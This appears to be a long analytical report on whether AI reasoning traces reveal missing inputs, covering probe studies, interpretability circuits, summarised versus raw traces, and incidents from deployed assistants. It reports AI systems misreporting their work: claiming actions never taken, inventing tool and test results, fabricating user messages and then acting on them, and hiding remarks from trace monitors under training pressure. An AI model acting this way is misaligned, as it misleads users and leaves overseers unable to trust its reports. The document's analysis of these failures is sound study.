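On matched pairs, the linear probes did 7 to 9 points better than the text baseline, which suggests that they detected something beyond the wording of the response. On the larger set of examples, the baseline did better. The signal is therefore real but modest, at least for probes that use only the run with the image.

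The difference probe's result looks much stronger, but its accuracy may come partly from how the researchers labeled responses. A response counts as non-mirage-like only if the model, without the image, says that it can't see one. The paper's description suggests that the no-image activations come from the model processing its own no-image response. If so, the probe could succeed by detecting that statement. The results for attention heads, which reach 81 percent for a linear probe on one benchmark, are probably too high as well, because the researchers reported the best test result among all the heads and layers.

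The main weakness is that the labels compare two responses, which is only a proxy for whether the model used the image. A model might read the chart carefully and arrive at the same 12 percent it would have guessed, and the rule would still label its response mirage-like. Ben-Levi and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their findings as correlational.

They also suggest that mirages come in two forms. In one, the model answers from the text of the question and ignores the image. In the other, it forms an internal representation of a false image and answers from that. As evidence, they point out that the probes worked best on VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions that give little away. They measured how much a question alone helps with

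log *p*(correct answer | question) − log *p*(correct answer | "What is the answer?").

For Ovis, this averaged 1.20 on MMMU-Pro and −0.41 on VQA-RAD, so the VQA-RAD questions made the correct answer slightly less likely. A model that produces a mirage on such a question has little text to rely on and may be inventing an image. The researchers present the idea that mirages take two forms as a hypothesis. If the two forms had distinct internal signatures, training probes separately on questions that seemed to need an image and questions that didn't might have improved accuracy, but it stayed at about 60 percent.

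The study can't settle whether a model registers an absent image, because every response it labels came from a run with the image present.

A developer who only wants to catch wrong images doesn't need to know what the model registered. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, used a separate network, CLIP, to compare each question with the supplied image. Their detector accepted about 10 percent of the blank and unrelated images. It works the same way whichever model will answer the question, so its success doesn't show what that model registered.

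### A default of not answering

A probe shows that information is present, but not where it came from or what effect it has. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried to trace whole chains of computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

Researchers built a replacement for parts of the model out of *features*, components that often correspond to something a person can name, such as "Texas" or "a harmful request". They then drew a graph of how the features active on one prompt influenced each other and the next word. Since the graph describes the replacement, they checked it by suppressing or boosting features in the real model.

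When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it couldn't find a record of him. The graph showed a group of "can't answer" features that seemed to be active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something. Features for unfamiliar names strengthened this group. When the prompt was about Michael Jordan instead, features for familiar people and known answers suppressed the group, and the model answered "Basketball". Boosting the known-answer features on the Batkin prompt made the model name a seemingly random sport.

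This suggests how a model might answer a question when it lacks the information to do so. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write. Several of the familiarity features were weakly active. His name had apparently triggered them and so suppressed the model's default of declining, even though the model didn't have the answer. When the researchers inhibited those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

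A missing chart might cause a similar failure. The "can't answer" features are also active when the assistant says it has too little information, and questions about sales growth are very familiar. If familiarity with the topic suppresses the default, the model would answer as though it had the chart. This is speculation, because the traced prompts concern facts that the model either learned in training or didn't, not missing attachments.

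The evidence for the circuit is also incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try. They had to push features well beyond their usual strength to change the model's behavior, and activating the unfamiliar-name features on the Jordan prompt didn't make the model decline to answer.

### Whether the model uses the signal

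A feature that must be pushed this hard to change a behavior may not normally cause that behavior. Che and Li (2026) tested this possibility in *Does the Model Use the Feature?* on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Earlier researchers had found a feature in it that responds to unfamiliar names.

Boosting this feature far above its natural range raised abstention on questions about unfamiliar names from 33 to 79 percent. But when Che and Li set it near the top of that range, abstention rose by only 1.5 points, which could easily be chance.

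They also swapped values between matched questions. *Installation* gives a question about a familiar name the value from a question about an unfamiliar one. *Removal* does the reverse. They expressed each effect as a fraction of the natural difference in abstention between the two kinds of question:

installation = (rise in abstention after the swap) / (natural difference)

removal = (fall in abstention after the swap) / (natural difference)

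For the Gemma feature, these fractions were only 0.12 and 0.07. A broader direction in Llama 3.1 8B, calculated from the average difference between familiar and unfamiliar names, gave 0.89 and 0.07. The natural difference in abstention was about 45 points, so installing the unfamiliar value raised abstention by about 40 points, but removing it lowered abstention by only 3. Llama therefore barely depended on the signal at that point in the network, even though installing it reproduced most of the natural difference. Other parts of the model may carry the same information and compensate when it is removed.

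Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found a starker version of this split in four models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. A probe separated made-up names from real ones perfectly, starting at the fifth layer. But pushing the activations in the probe's direction made the models fabricate more, apparently because it strengthened a mechanism that copies the name into the answer. Rotating the direction by 15 degrees toward one associated with refusal raised one kind of refusal from 13 to 60 percent on a held-out test.

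*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares how well probes and steering directions transfer between models. A probe for answerability kept 89 to 96 percent of its above-chance performance when researchers applied it to another model. A steering direction that made one model answer "unknown" had only 30 to 79 percent of the effect of the second model's own direction. The study also suggests that some probes may simply detect a model's uncertainty. Its probe flagged uncertain wrong answers more often than confident wrong ones, but it distinguished them no better than a measure of the model's uncertainty about the first word of its answer.

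These experiments mostly concern facts that a model never learned, so they are only indirect evidence about missing inputs. They do show that finding a reliable "chart missing" signal wouldn't establish that the signal affects what the model writes. Showing that boosting the signal makes the model abstain wouldn't be enough either. *Dr. No* (2026) reports that boosting abstention features in models that accept images made them abstain more on unanswerable questions, especially where they had rarely abstained before. That is useful for changing a model, but by Che and Li's standard it doesn't show that the model normally relies on those features.

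### Written steps that don't match the computation

Lindsey and colleagues also traced cases in which Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote out its reasoning. When it had to find the square root of 0.64, the graph showed it working from the square root of 64, which matched its written reasoning. It had more trouble with the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly.

In one case, the model claimed to have used a calculator, though it didn't have one. The graph showed no sign of a real calculation, which suggests that the model guessed. This is similar to an imagined chart, because the model wrote that a number came from a tool it didn't have. The researchers caution that their method could have missed part of the computation.

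In another case, the user said they had worked out the problem by hand and got 4. The model had to find the cosine and multiply it by 5. It wrote that the cosine was 0.8, as if it had calculated this, and then multiplied to get 4. According to the graph, the 0.8 came from dividing the user's 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model's written steps changed to reach the new one. On the square-root problem, the model reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested.

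Unlike the hint experiments, the graph shows where in the written steps the hint entered. A developer could use the same approach to check whether "50 million" in a trace came from the chart or from the user's earlier messages. But Lindsey and colleagues chose simple examples and had a good idea of what they would find, so their results are evidence that such mismatches occur but don't establish how often.

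### What a model can put into words

A model might register a gap in a form it can't easily report. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) describes a way to find the internal contents that a model is ready to put into words.

Their *Jacobian lens* measures how a small change in a layer's activations would change what the model is likely to write, either immediately or later in its response. For layer ℓ, they calculate

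*J*_ℓ = average of ∂*h*_final / ∂*h*_ℓ,

where *h*_ℓ is the activation at that layer and *h*_final is the activation from which the model produces a word. The average covers many positions in 1,000 different texts. Applying *J*_ℓ to a new activation produces a ranked list of the words that it tends to make the model say. Averaging matters because it picks out what the model could say in many situations, whether or not it says it in this one.

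When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the response. In other tests, it showed the model detecting a bug in code and treating suspicious search results as an attempt to manipulate it. After a failed upload, a developer could use the lens to look for words like "missing" or "blank".

Gurnee and colleagues found that most of what a model represents lies outside the set of contents it can put into words. With that set suppressed, a model can still write fluently and make many automatic inferences, but it struggles with more complex reasoning. When a reasoning trace doesn't mention missing context, the model could still represent the gap. Asking "Did you receive a chart?" should often reveal the gap if the model can put it into words, but otherwise a probe might detect it while the model denies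 that anything is missing.

The lens can't yet separate these cases reliably. It covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it could miss a concept like "no image attached", and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. The model may therefore represent the gap even if "missing" doesn't appear in a reading.

### Three explanations for silence

One explanation for a trace that doesn't mention a missing chart is that the model never represented that the chart was missing. This explanation draws support from Ahmed and colleagues' argument that ordinary training gives a model no guidance about missing images, and from the attention hypothesis in *AbsenceBench*.

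Lindsey and colleagues found a related failure in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked it to combine the first letters of several words, which spelled "bomb", and explain how to make one. The model wrote the word piece by piece without combining the letters internally, and it began to answer a request it would normally refuse. A model could likewise receive a prompt that mentions "the chart" but includes no image, and never combine these two facts into "the chart is missing".

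This explanation is hard to confirm with measurements inside the model. If a probe fails to find a signal, the signal may still be in another layer or in a form that a linear classifier can't read.

Another explanation is that the model represented the gap but didn't write it down. *Unveiling the Response of Large Vision-Language Models to Visually Absent Tokens* (Kim, Ryu and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest support. It found that models often treat something mentioned in a question as if it were in the image, yet certain neurons consistently signaled that it wasn't there, and the researchers could use those neurons to correct the answers. Lavi and colleagues found a similar signal. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) offers more general support from arithmetic, where activations often contained enough information to produce the correct answer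 even though the written reasoning was wrong.

But Kim and colleagues' models had an image to check the question against. Detecting that an image contains no frying pan may be easier than detecting that no image was provided.

The remaining possibility is that the model wrote about the gap in its trace, then overrode it and answered without mentioning it. The missing-premise experiments are strong evidence for this, since DeepSeek-R1 usually expressed doubt in its trace and then answered anyway. Liu and colleagues studied how this happens by interrupting traces and asking for an immediate answer. In more than half of the traces that had run out of space without reaching a conclusion, the model could correctly say "I don't know" when interrupted. It did so less often, and with less confidence, than in traces that went on to abstain. This suggests that a tendency to keep solving the problem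 competes with recognition of the gap and often overrides it.

On math problems, it seems common for models to write that information is missing and then answer anyway. For missing images, the evidence doesn't yet show whether models usually fail to represent the gap or represent it without writing it down. The answer would affect how developers fix the problem. A model that never represents the gap needs something to make it noticeable, such as a placeholder in the context or training examples with missing images. If the model already represents the gap, rewarding it for telling the user may be enough.

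## How the displayed reasoning differs from the model's own

Most developers can't inspect a model's activations, and with the leading commercial models they can't read the raw reasoning trace either. Their applications receive a summary, an encrypted copy, or nothing readable.

OpenAI doesn't expose the raw reasoning of the models it hosts, and it returns a summary only if the developer asks for one. Google's developer documentation page *Gemini thinking* describes much the same arrangement. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no display setting returns the raw text, and the summary comes from a different model than the one the developer called.

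| Model | Raw trace | What the developer gets by default |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's hosted models | Withheld | The answer, with a summary on request |
| Gemini | Withheld | The answer, with a summary on request |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and newer Claude models | Withheld | An empty reasoning field, with a summary on request |
| Claude 4 to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | Withheld | A summary |
| gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight models | Available | The raw trace, if the host follows OpenAI's advice |

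The advice in the last row, that hosts should return the raw trace unless a request excludes it, comes from OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*. According to an earlier edition of Anthropic's *extended thinking* documentation, Claude Sonnet 3.7 still returned its full trace after the Claude 4 models had switched to summaries.

Much of the evidence about what traces reveal therefore comes from open models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. Developers who use current commercial models see something other than the raw trace, so rates measured on raw traces may not apply to what they see.

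### What a summary can lose

Suppose a user asks about the notice period in an attached contract, and the attachment fails. The following trace and summary are both invented.

> *This raw trace is invented.* The user wants the notice period in the attached contract. I don't see a contract, only the question. Office leases usually require three to six months' notice, and six is safer to plan around. I'll say six months and suggest they check the clause.

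> *This summary is invented.* I'm working out the notice period in the user's contract. Office leases usually require three to six months, so I'll give the safer figure of six and suggest checking the clause.

The summary describes most of the trace fairly, but it leaves out the one sentence a developer needs, which mentions the missing file. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas of the model's thinking. The missing file is a key idea for debugging, but a summarizer could easily treat it as a passing remark if the rest of the trace is about leases.

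Suppose the raw traces mention the missing file in 80 of 100 failed uploads, and the summarizer keeps three quarters of those mentions. Then 60 summaries mention the missing file and 40 don't, although only 20 raw traces left it out. An outside developer can't measure how many mentions the summarizer drops without the raw traces.

The displayed reasoning may leave out less on older Claude models. On Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models, its first few lines are more detailed than the rest. Fan and colleagues found that doubt about a missing number usually appears early in the reasoning, so those detailed lines might preserve it.

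A summary can also read exactly like the model's own thoughts. OpenAI's documentation includes a sample summary for the question "What is the capital of France?" The summary is written in the first person and mentions that it might be nice to add a hint of Paris's charm, but the answer is one plain sentence that doesn't include this. A reader can't tell whether the model considered the idea and dropped it or the summarizer added it.

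The summarizer has its own context, which could also be incomplete. If it receives an empty or truncated piece of the trace, it might write "There is no text here to summarize." If an application displays this sentence under the heading "Thinking", the main model would seem to be missing the user's document. This example is hypothetical, but Anthropic documents a related case. When a response stops early, a reasoning field can contain a stock sentence instead of reasoning: "This part of the response was interrupted before it finished."

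Several newer Claude models also write *progress updates*, short notes for the person watching, between tool calls. These arrive in the same kind of field as reasoning, and when summaries are on, a developer can't tell the two apart. The model may therefore have written a note such as "Read the contract, now checking the notice clause" for an audience, which would make it more like an answer than a trace.

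An empty reasoning field is even harder to interpret. The developer may have left summaries off, the provider may have redacted the reasoning for safety, or Gemini may have returned no summary because the request was simple. An empty field therefore doesn't show that the model wrote nothing about a missing file. Asking the model to include its reasoning in the answer isn't a reliable workaround, because several newer Claude models may refuse.

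OpenAI and Google both report how many reasoning tokens a response used, even when the trace itself is hidden. If commercial models write more when a fact is missing, as DeepSeek-R1 did, an unusually high count on an easy question may be a sign of a missing fact, even if the displayed summary doesn't mention it.

### Earlier reasoning as context

The model that did the reasoning never receives the summary. On the next turn, the application sends back the encrypted copy of the reasoning, and the provider's server decrypts it and either includes it in the context or leaves it out. A request log can show whether a chart was sent, but it shows earlier reasoning only as an unreadable string, which the server may have discarded.

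By default, GPT-5.6 models receive their reasoning from earlier turns, while earlier OpenAI models don't. Anthropic's newer models also receive theirs, and these now include a Haiku model, Claude Haiku 5.5.

Changing models can remove earlier reasoning even when the default is to keep it. If a conversation switches from Claude Fable 5.1 to Claude Opus 5.5, the earlier reasoning disappears without an error message. Switching in the other direction on Anthropic's own interface preserves it. OpenAI removes reasoning when a conversation switches to another model family and, from GPT-6.2 on, also when the application edits an earlier message. Its responses include a field that shows developers why reasoning was removed.

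Suppose a user asks a model to think of a number from 1 to 10 and keep it secret. The model's trace reads "I'll pick 4," and it replies "Done." In the next turn, the user asks what the number was.

If the trace is still in the context, the model can read the secret number, 4. Otherwise, the context contains only the request, the word "Done" and the new question, none of which includes the number. The model may well name a number anyway. Its new trace might even include "I picked 7 earlier," which would be an imagined input, like an imagined chart.

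Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tested 17 models on a version of this game. Each trial contained the request, an acknowledgment that the model had thought of a number, and one question, such as "Is the number you're thinking of 3?" They asked about each number in 200 separate trials. For an honest player with a number in mind,

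P(yes to 1) + P(yes to 2) + … + P(yes to 10) = 1,

because exactly one of the ten questions deserves a "yes", whatever the number is. For seven of the models the sum was 0, so they denied every number. DeepSeek-R1's sum was 0.64.

One version of GPT-4o had a sum of 1.085, which is close to 1, but this was probably a coincidence. Its sum was 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3, and 0.08 when the range was 1 to 20.

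The acknowledgment had the same wording in every trial, which suggests that the researchers supplied it. If so, the reasoning models never had a turn to pick a number. The test would then be a poor measure of whether they can keep a secret, though it would simulate well what happens after an interface deletes the reasoning that contained the secret.

The same version of GPT-4o said "yes" to 7 in 60.5 percent of trials, far more often than to any other number. A model that favors one number this strongly can repeat its earlier pick without remembering it. If it picked numbers in proportion to its "yes" rates, two independent picks would match about 36 percent of the time. A secret that is hard to guess twice, such as a random eight-digit number, is therefore a better test of whether earlier reasoning survived.

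### Keeping and discarding the trace

*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) describes a more direct experiment, which compares the same models with and without their earlier traces. Four open reasoning models each chose a secret word, and a program guessed letters. After four turns, the researchers made several copies of the conversation. In one copy, they asked the model to reveal its word. In each of the others, they asked whether the secret word was a particular candidate. There were five candidates, including the revealed word, and all of them fit the letters so far. The model passed if it said "yes" to the revealed word and "no" to the rest.

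The models each passed in 2 to 12 percent of 50 games when the researchers discarded the traces, and in 82 to 98 percent when they kept them.

Keeping the traces was less effective in a second game, in which the model played a patient with a secret disease. Pass rates rose from 2–26 percent to 16–82 percent. Qwen3-32B barely improved, and it often gave the disease away during the conversation. A model may not make good use of its own reasoning even when it is in the context, as with any other input.

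Baldelli and colleagues also give a proof that a model can't reliably play such games from the visible conversation alone. Suppose the conversation so far fits both "cat" and "car", and the user guesses T. The two words require different replies, but the model has the same input in both cases, so its chance of giving each reply is the same whichever word is the secret. The proof assumes that the secret could be either word. A model that always chooses "cat" after the same opening can work out its choice again each turn, just as a model that always picks 7 can.

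In Hangman, GPT-OSS-120B often confirmed several different words as its secret, so a confident "yes" did not prove that it had ever chosen the word. The smaller GPT-OSS-20B tended instead to deny every word.

The same problem arises when a developer asks a model, "Why did you delete that file?" If the reasoning is no longer in its context, the model can see only the deletion and its result, and must infer a reason from them. The inference may be right, since the same model would often reason the same way twice, but the wording of the explanation may not show that it is a reconstruction.

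Instead of keeping the whole trace, Baldelli and colleagues gave models a private block of notes, usually under 100 tokens, which took up about a tenth of the space. In the most successful version, the software had the models rewrite their notes at a fixed point in every turn, and they passed 76 to 100 percent of the Hangman games. Developers can read such notes, unlike an encrypted trace, but the model still chooses what to write in them.

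### A fault that discarded earlier reasoning

In spring 2026, this kind of loss affected users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that the assistant normally keeps its reasoning in the conversation so that it can see why it made earlier edits. On March 26, Anthropic released a change that was supposed to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour.

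Because of a bug, the software cleared the model's earlier reasoning on every later turn of the session and kept only the latest block. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, even the reasoning from the current turn disappeared. The model kept working, but with less and less record of why it had chosen its actions. Users noticed that it forgot things, repeated itself and made odd choices of tools.

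These symptoms look like a worse model, and the listed complaints don't include the model reporting that its reasoning was missing. Anthropic needed over a week to find the cause, partly because an unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most sessions. Usage limits were a clue outside the conversations, since Anthropic believes the bug made users reach them sooner. With the reasoning removed, the software could no longer reuse stored computation from earlier requests. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

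Someone who read only one trace from an affected session might have found nothing wrong with it, because the trace could have accurately described how the model reasoned from the context it still had.

### Policies that aren't in the prompt

A trace can also refer to a document that the model has seen only in training. OpenAI reports that reasoning allows its models to follow specific guidelines and policies that the company has set. A developer can teach a policy by including its text while a model writes example traces, then removing the text and training on those traces. The model learns to reason about the policy without having the text in its context.

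> *Invented trace.* The policy doesn't allow me to promise a refund before an agent has reviewed the case. I'll explain the process instead.

If a shop's customer service assistant mentions a refund rule in its reasoning trace, the model may be applying a general rule from training, and the shop's policy file may have failed to load. A developer might wrongly assume that the policy was in the prompt, or search the prompt in vain for a rule they dislike. A detail found only in the shop's policy, such as an unusual 47-day limit on returns, would be much better evidence that the file loaded.

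The model's context can also include text the developer didn't write. Anthropic's interface, for example, adds the reasoning settings and effort level to the prompt. If a trace mentions an instruction about effort, the model may therefore have received one, even if the developer didn't write it.

### Training pressure on the trace

Developers who find an unwelcome remark in a trace might be tempted to train it away. For example, a company might notice that its model often writes "I can't see the chart" and then makes up a number. The company might then penalize traces that contain such remarks, while its grader still rewards confident answers.

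The model can avoid the penalty by asking the user for the chart, but it then loses the reward for a confident answer. If it instead makes up the number without the remark, it avoids the penalty and keeps the reward, so training would favor that behavior. Users would still get invented numbers, but developers would no longer have the remark to warn them.

Rewarding a reassuring remark can fail in a similar way. A model rewarded for writing "I have checked that the chart is present" can get the reward by writing the sentence every time. If the sentence appears in 98 percent of traces with a chart and 97 percent of traces without one, it is almost worthless as evidence that the chart is present.

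If a model is rewarded for telling the user that a chart is missing, it gains nothing by hiding the gap in its trace. This is the main argument for grading the answer and leaving the trace out of the reward. Training on the answer could still change the trace, because the same weights produce both.

There is also a reasonable case for training traces directly when the developer knows what context the model had. In an experiment that removes half the charts, a grader can reward the remark "I can't see the chart" only when it is accurate, so a model can't maximize its reward by writing it every time. But what the model learns may not transfer to other cases. In Ahmed and colleagues' experiments, a model trained to decline black images continued to accept wrong images.

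How much this pressure can distort a trace depends partly on how well the model can control what it writes there. A developer could test this by telling a model to use an attached chart but never mention it in its reasoning, then counting the runs in which the trace omits the chart and the answer is still correct. If the model usually succeeds, a trace that doesn't mention a chart is even weaker evidence that the chart was missing. The developer needs the raw trace for this test, because a summarizer could omit the chart even if the model mentioned it. The developer also needs to repeat the test for each new model, because a change in training can alter the result.

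## Cases from deployed systems

When a deployed product is missing an input, someone first has to discover that, often with only an odd answer to go on, whereas researchers running an experiment know which input they removed. OpenAI has looked for a broader problem, deception, by running an automated monitor over the reasoning traces from a large, representative set of real conversations. The monitor flagged about 4.8 percent of o3's responses as deceptive and about 2.1 percent of those from a near-final version of gpt-5-thinking.

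OpenAI also tested the monitor on an internal dataset of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations, and estimated a precision of 81 percent and a recall of 84 percent. Out of 10,000 o3 responses, the monitor would flag 480. If the same precision and recall held in real use, about 389 of those would be deceptive. They would make up 84 percent of all the deceptive responses, so the total would be about 463.

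The precision could easily be lower in real use, where most responses are honest and the monitor has many chances to raise a false alarm. The comparison between the models is more robust. False alarms should raise both rates by about the same amount, so they mostly cancel out:

(4.8 − 2.1) / 0.84 ≈ 3.2.

If the monitor catches 84 percent of deceptive responses from either model, o3 gave about three more of them per hundred than gpt-5-thinking.

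OpenAI's later tests provide evidence against another possible explanation for the drop in the flagged rate, that gpt-5-thinking's traces were harder to interpret. In April 2026, OpenAI added results to the system card showing that gpt-5-thinking's traces were, on average, more monitorable than o3's on the measure described earlier, which combines true positive and true negative rates. Monitors that read the traces also did substantially better than monitors that saw only the models' actions and final outputs. But the monitor in these tests was gpt-5-thinking, which may be especially good at reading traces like its own.

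These rates are weak evidence about missing inputs, because they combine many kinds of deception, some of them minor. OpenAI sorted the flagged responses into categories and found that gpt-5-thinking did better than o3 in all but one, in which the system prompt requires the model to cite sources and the model decides not to. OpenAI notes that in many of these cases there are no relevant sources to cite. The model then lacks an input that the instruction assumes it has, as when a user asks about a chart that isn't attached. Leaving out the citation is mild compared with making up references, which OpenAI's older o1-preview sometimes did when it had no web search to check them.

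Even a severe problem with missing inputs would barely affect the overall rate. If one o3 request in 1,000 concerned an image that failed to upload, and o3 answered 87 percent of these deceptively, as it did in OpenAI's chart test, those responses would account for less than 0.1 of the 4.8 percentage points. The monitor would also probably miss many imagined inputs, since an answer based on an imagined chart is consistent with its trace.

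### Claims to have run code

OpenAI acknowledges that o3 sometimes made false claims about actions it had taken, said it had completed tasks when it hadn't, or made up past experiences. It cites *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, by Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues, for the false claims about actions. The developer's admission is strong confirmation that the behavior occurred, but it doesn't establish how often.

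Halstead and Westover describe a related case with o3-mini, a smaller model. They gave it code and asked for the result, insisting that it follow the algorithm exactly as written. They report that when a reasoning model gets certain requests that are too difficult for it, its chain of thought frequently shows intentional deception.

Anyone can run the code and find that the model's result is wrong, but a wrong result could be an honest mistake. If the trace shows the model deciding to skip the calculation and make up a number, then the answer conceals what the model did. Halstead and Westover point out that when a model doesn't write a trace, it can be unclear whether the cause is hallucination, a bias toward pleasing the user, or deliberate deception.

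They probably saw only a summary of the trace, since OpenAI withholds the raw reasoning of its hosted models. A summary that describes a decision to make up a number is still useful evidence.

### Tool results that no tool returned

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code reported that it sometimes made up tool results. The hobbyist therealjhuber gave a detailed first-hand account in *When Your AI Pair Programmer Starts Making Sh\*t Up*. He had Claude Code write an app while Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, reviewed each change. He had switched to a new model, Claude Opus 4.8, two days earlier.

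At 2:37 a.m. on May 30, the model wrote in its description of a code change that it had found a prompt injection, which is text planted to make a model follow an attacker's instructions. It said the text had appeared when it read a guide to building the app, but the guide itself didn't contain it. Two minutes later, the model searched for the text, found nothing and retracted the claim.

At 2:51, the model reported the injection again, this time saying it was in the output of a Codex review, and asked the user what to do. The user chose to investigate, then asked whether the injection was real. The model searched the review files and replied that it had made the whole thing up.

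The user then asked the model to summarize the work for a fresh session and told it not to hallucinate. The model wrote in the summary that a command had returned a long run of meaningless numbers, but the command had returned an empty list. The model noticed this mistake when it reread the summary.

The third case is the closest to a missing input. An empty list can be a valid result, but it gives the model almost nothing to describe. The first two cases are stranger, because nothing in the task called for a prompt injection. therealjhuber suspects that the model's instructions contributed, since they described defenses against such attacks at length. He also thinks the very long session made errors more likely. Both explanations are plausible, but he didn't test either.

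One weakness of this account is that Claude wrote much of it. Claude described the night's events, extracted the quotations from its own transcript, and ran the searches that found no injection. The user's question also suggested hallucination as an explanation, which Claude could have accepted too readily. But Claude's story had already changed in a way that supports this explanation, since it had reported the same malicious text in two different places.

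yurukusa (2026), in *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?*, summarizes similar complaints that users posted to Claude Code's issue tracker on GitHub. The typical problem has three steps:

1. The model calls several tools at once.
2. One call fails, so the software cancels the others. Their results come back empty or with a cancellation notice.
3. The model writes the output it expected, such as a message that all tests passed.

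These are user reports that Anthropic may not have confirmed, and yurukusa's summary of them is second-hand. The summary's author also sells a handbook about this kind of failure, so has some interest in making it seem common.

In *AbsenceBench*, a visible label helped models find deleted lines. The reports, if accurate, qualify that hopeful finding, because a cancellation notice is also a visible label and the model apparently sometimes invented a result anyway. Inventing a result is easier to explain when the model receives an empty result with no notice, since that could also mean success.

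Another post, *Two unrelated Claude Code Opus 4.8 failures hit the same week* (Yurukusa, 2026), describes a user who asked about flights. The model quoted $891 per person before its search had returned anything. The search then found a price of about $645. The quoted price was about 38 percent higher than the real one, though Yurukusa calls it roughly double. A 38 percent error is harder to catch, because $891 is a believable fare.

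The same post mentions a user who checked the raw log after the model claimed to have used a tool. The log contained no record of the call. The log is much better evidence than the wording of the claim, since a model can describe real and invented results in the same way.

Yurukusa recommends going back to Opus 4.7, but acknowledges having no controlled test showing that this solves the problem. Anthropic found that honesty in tasks involving tools was "markedly improved" in Opus 4.8, which was, for example, much less likely than any earlier model to leave flaws in code unreported. Both accounts could be true, because a model can become more honest about flawed code while still inventing the results of cancelled calls. So many people use Claude Code that even a very rare failure would produce regular complaints.

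### A test of code that never existed

A user of Google Antigravity, another programming assistant, checked a false report of success more thoroughly. According to the user's forum post, *Antigravity bug*, the assistant reported that a component called RateLimiter had passed all its tests. The user searched the project's history and found that RateLimiter did not exist in any version. The only files changed in the past hour were some unrelated logs.

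This rules out the possibility that the assistant wrote the component and later deleted it from the saved history. The user concluded that the assistant had hallucinated the test results. But according to the post's title, the "Accept all" function also reported success without writing any files. The application may therefore have accepted the assistant's changes, failed to save them, and reported success to the assistant.

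If so, the application would be partly responsible for the mistake, and the model's trace could accurately describe the false report it received. The project's history can't show whether the model received that report or invented it, but a log of the tool calls could, because it would show whether a test ran and what it returned.

### Messages that no user sent

Claude Code has also invented instructions. Edward James Young reports that he and a colleague saw this several times over a couple of days, while the assistant was autonomously monitoring the training of AI models. Between checks, it wrote messages that began with "Human:" and then acted on them. Some contained instructions to change how it was monitoring the training, and it followed them.

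The users could identify the fake messages because they knew what they had typed. Someone who read only the assistant's later reasoning might have concluded that the user had changed the instructions. The trace would accurately reflect what the model was responding to but wrongly attribute it to the user.

The control tokens in a chat template mark the real user's messages, but a model can still write text that looks like a user message. If that text stays in the context, the model may later treat it as a genuine instruction.

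yurukusa's list includes a similar report, in which the model invented a user instruction after a partly cancelled batch of tool calls. Anthropic has also changed Claude Code's notifications about background tasks so that they state explicitly that no human has said anything. The purpose is to keep the assistant from acting on approvals that it made up. This isn't a statement about Young's case, but it suggests that Anthropic takes this kind of failure seriously.

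### A model that disputed the date

In November 2025, Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release and told it that the year was 2025. The model disputed the date, and when he showed it news articles and images from that year, it insisted that they were fake. According to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*, the model listed the "dead giveaways" that supposedly showed the material was AI-generated.

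Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) explains that Karpathy then realized he hadn't turned on the model's search tool. Once it could search, Gemini accepted the date. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* quotes its response: "I am suffering from a massive case of temporal shock right now."

The missing tool explains only part of this, because the model had plenty of evidence of the date in its context and used it badly. Its criticisms of the articles suggest that it had processed them, but it gave more weight to its own assumption about the year, which must have come from its training, than to what the user told it.

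Turning on the search tool served as an informal restoration experiment, since the model gained a new source of information and then reversed its position. This suggests that Gemini gave more weight to search results than to articles from the user, which would often be sensible because users can fabricate articles. But Karpathy had also been arguing with the model for some time, and a single conversation can't show how much that affected the result. The published quotations come from the model's replies to Karpathy, so they don't show whether the lack of search ever appeared in its reasoning.

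### Inputs the user never wrote

Reasoning can also reveal text that an application adds to the context without showing it to the user. *Gemini 3 pro fast ruminating after was asked one simple question*, a post on Google's developer forum, contains what appears to be raw reasoning from Gemini 3. The user had asked a coding assistant in Russian whether some files were safe to delete.

The model drafted a reply and planned to send it with a tool called notify_user. It then checked the list at the top of its prompt to see whether it had that tool. It wrote out at least 16 tool names, including browser_subagent, grep_search and read_terminal. It also quoted an instruction to respond like a helpful software engineer.

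The list is probably genuine. It contains many specific names in alphabetical order, as one would expect if the model copied them from its context. A model that knew the names only from training would be less likely to produce so many in perfect order. The instruction is weaker evidence because developers often include similar ones and a model could easily guess the wording.

The reasoning is less clear about notify_user itself. It first describes the tool as unavailable, then as present in another section of the prompt. Both could be true if the application mentioned the tool in its instructions but left it off the list. The user had no way to check this, though a developer could do so in seconds by reading the prompt.

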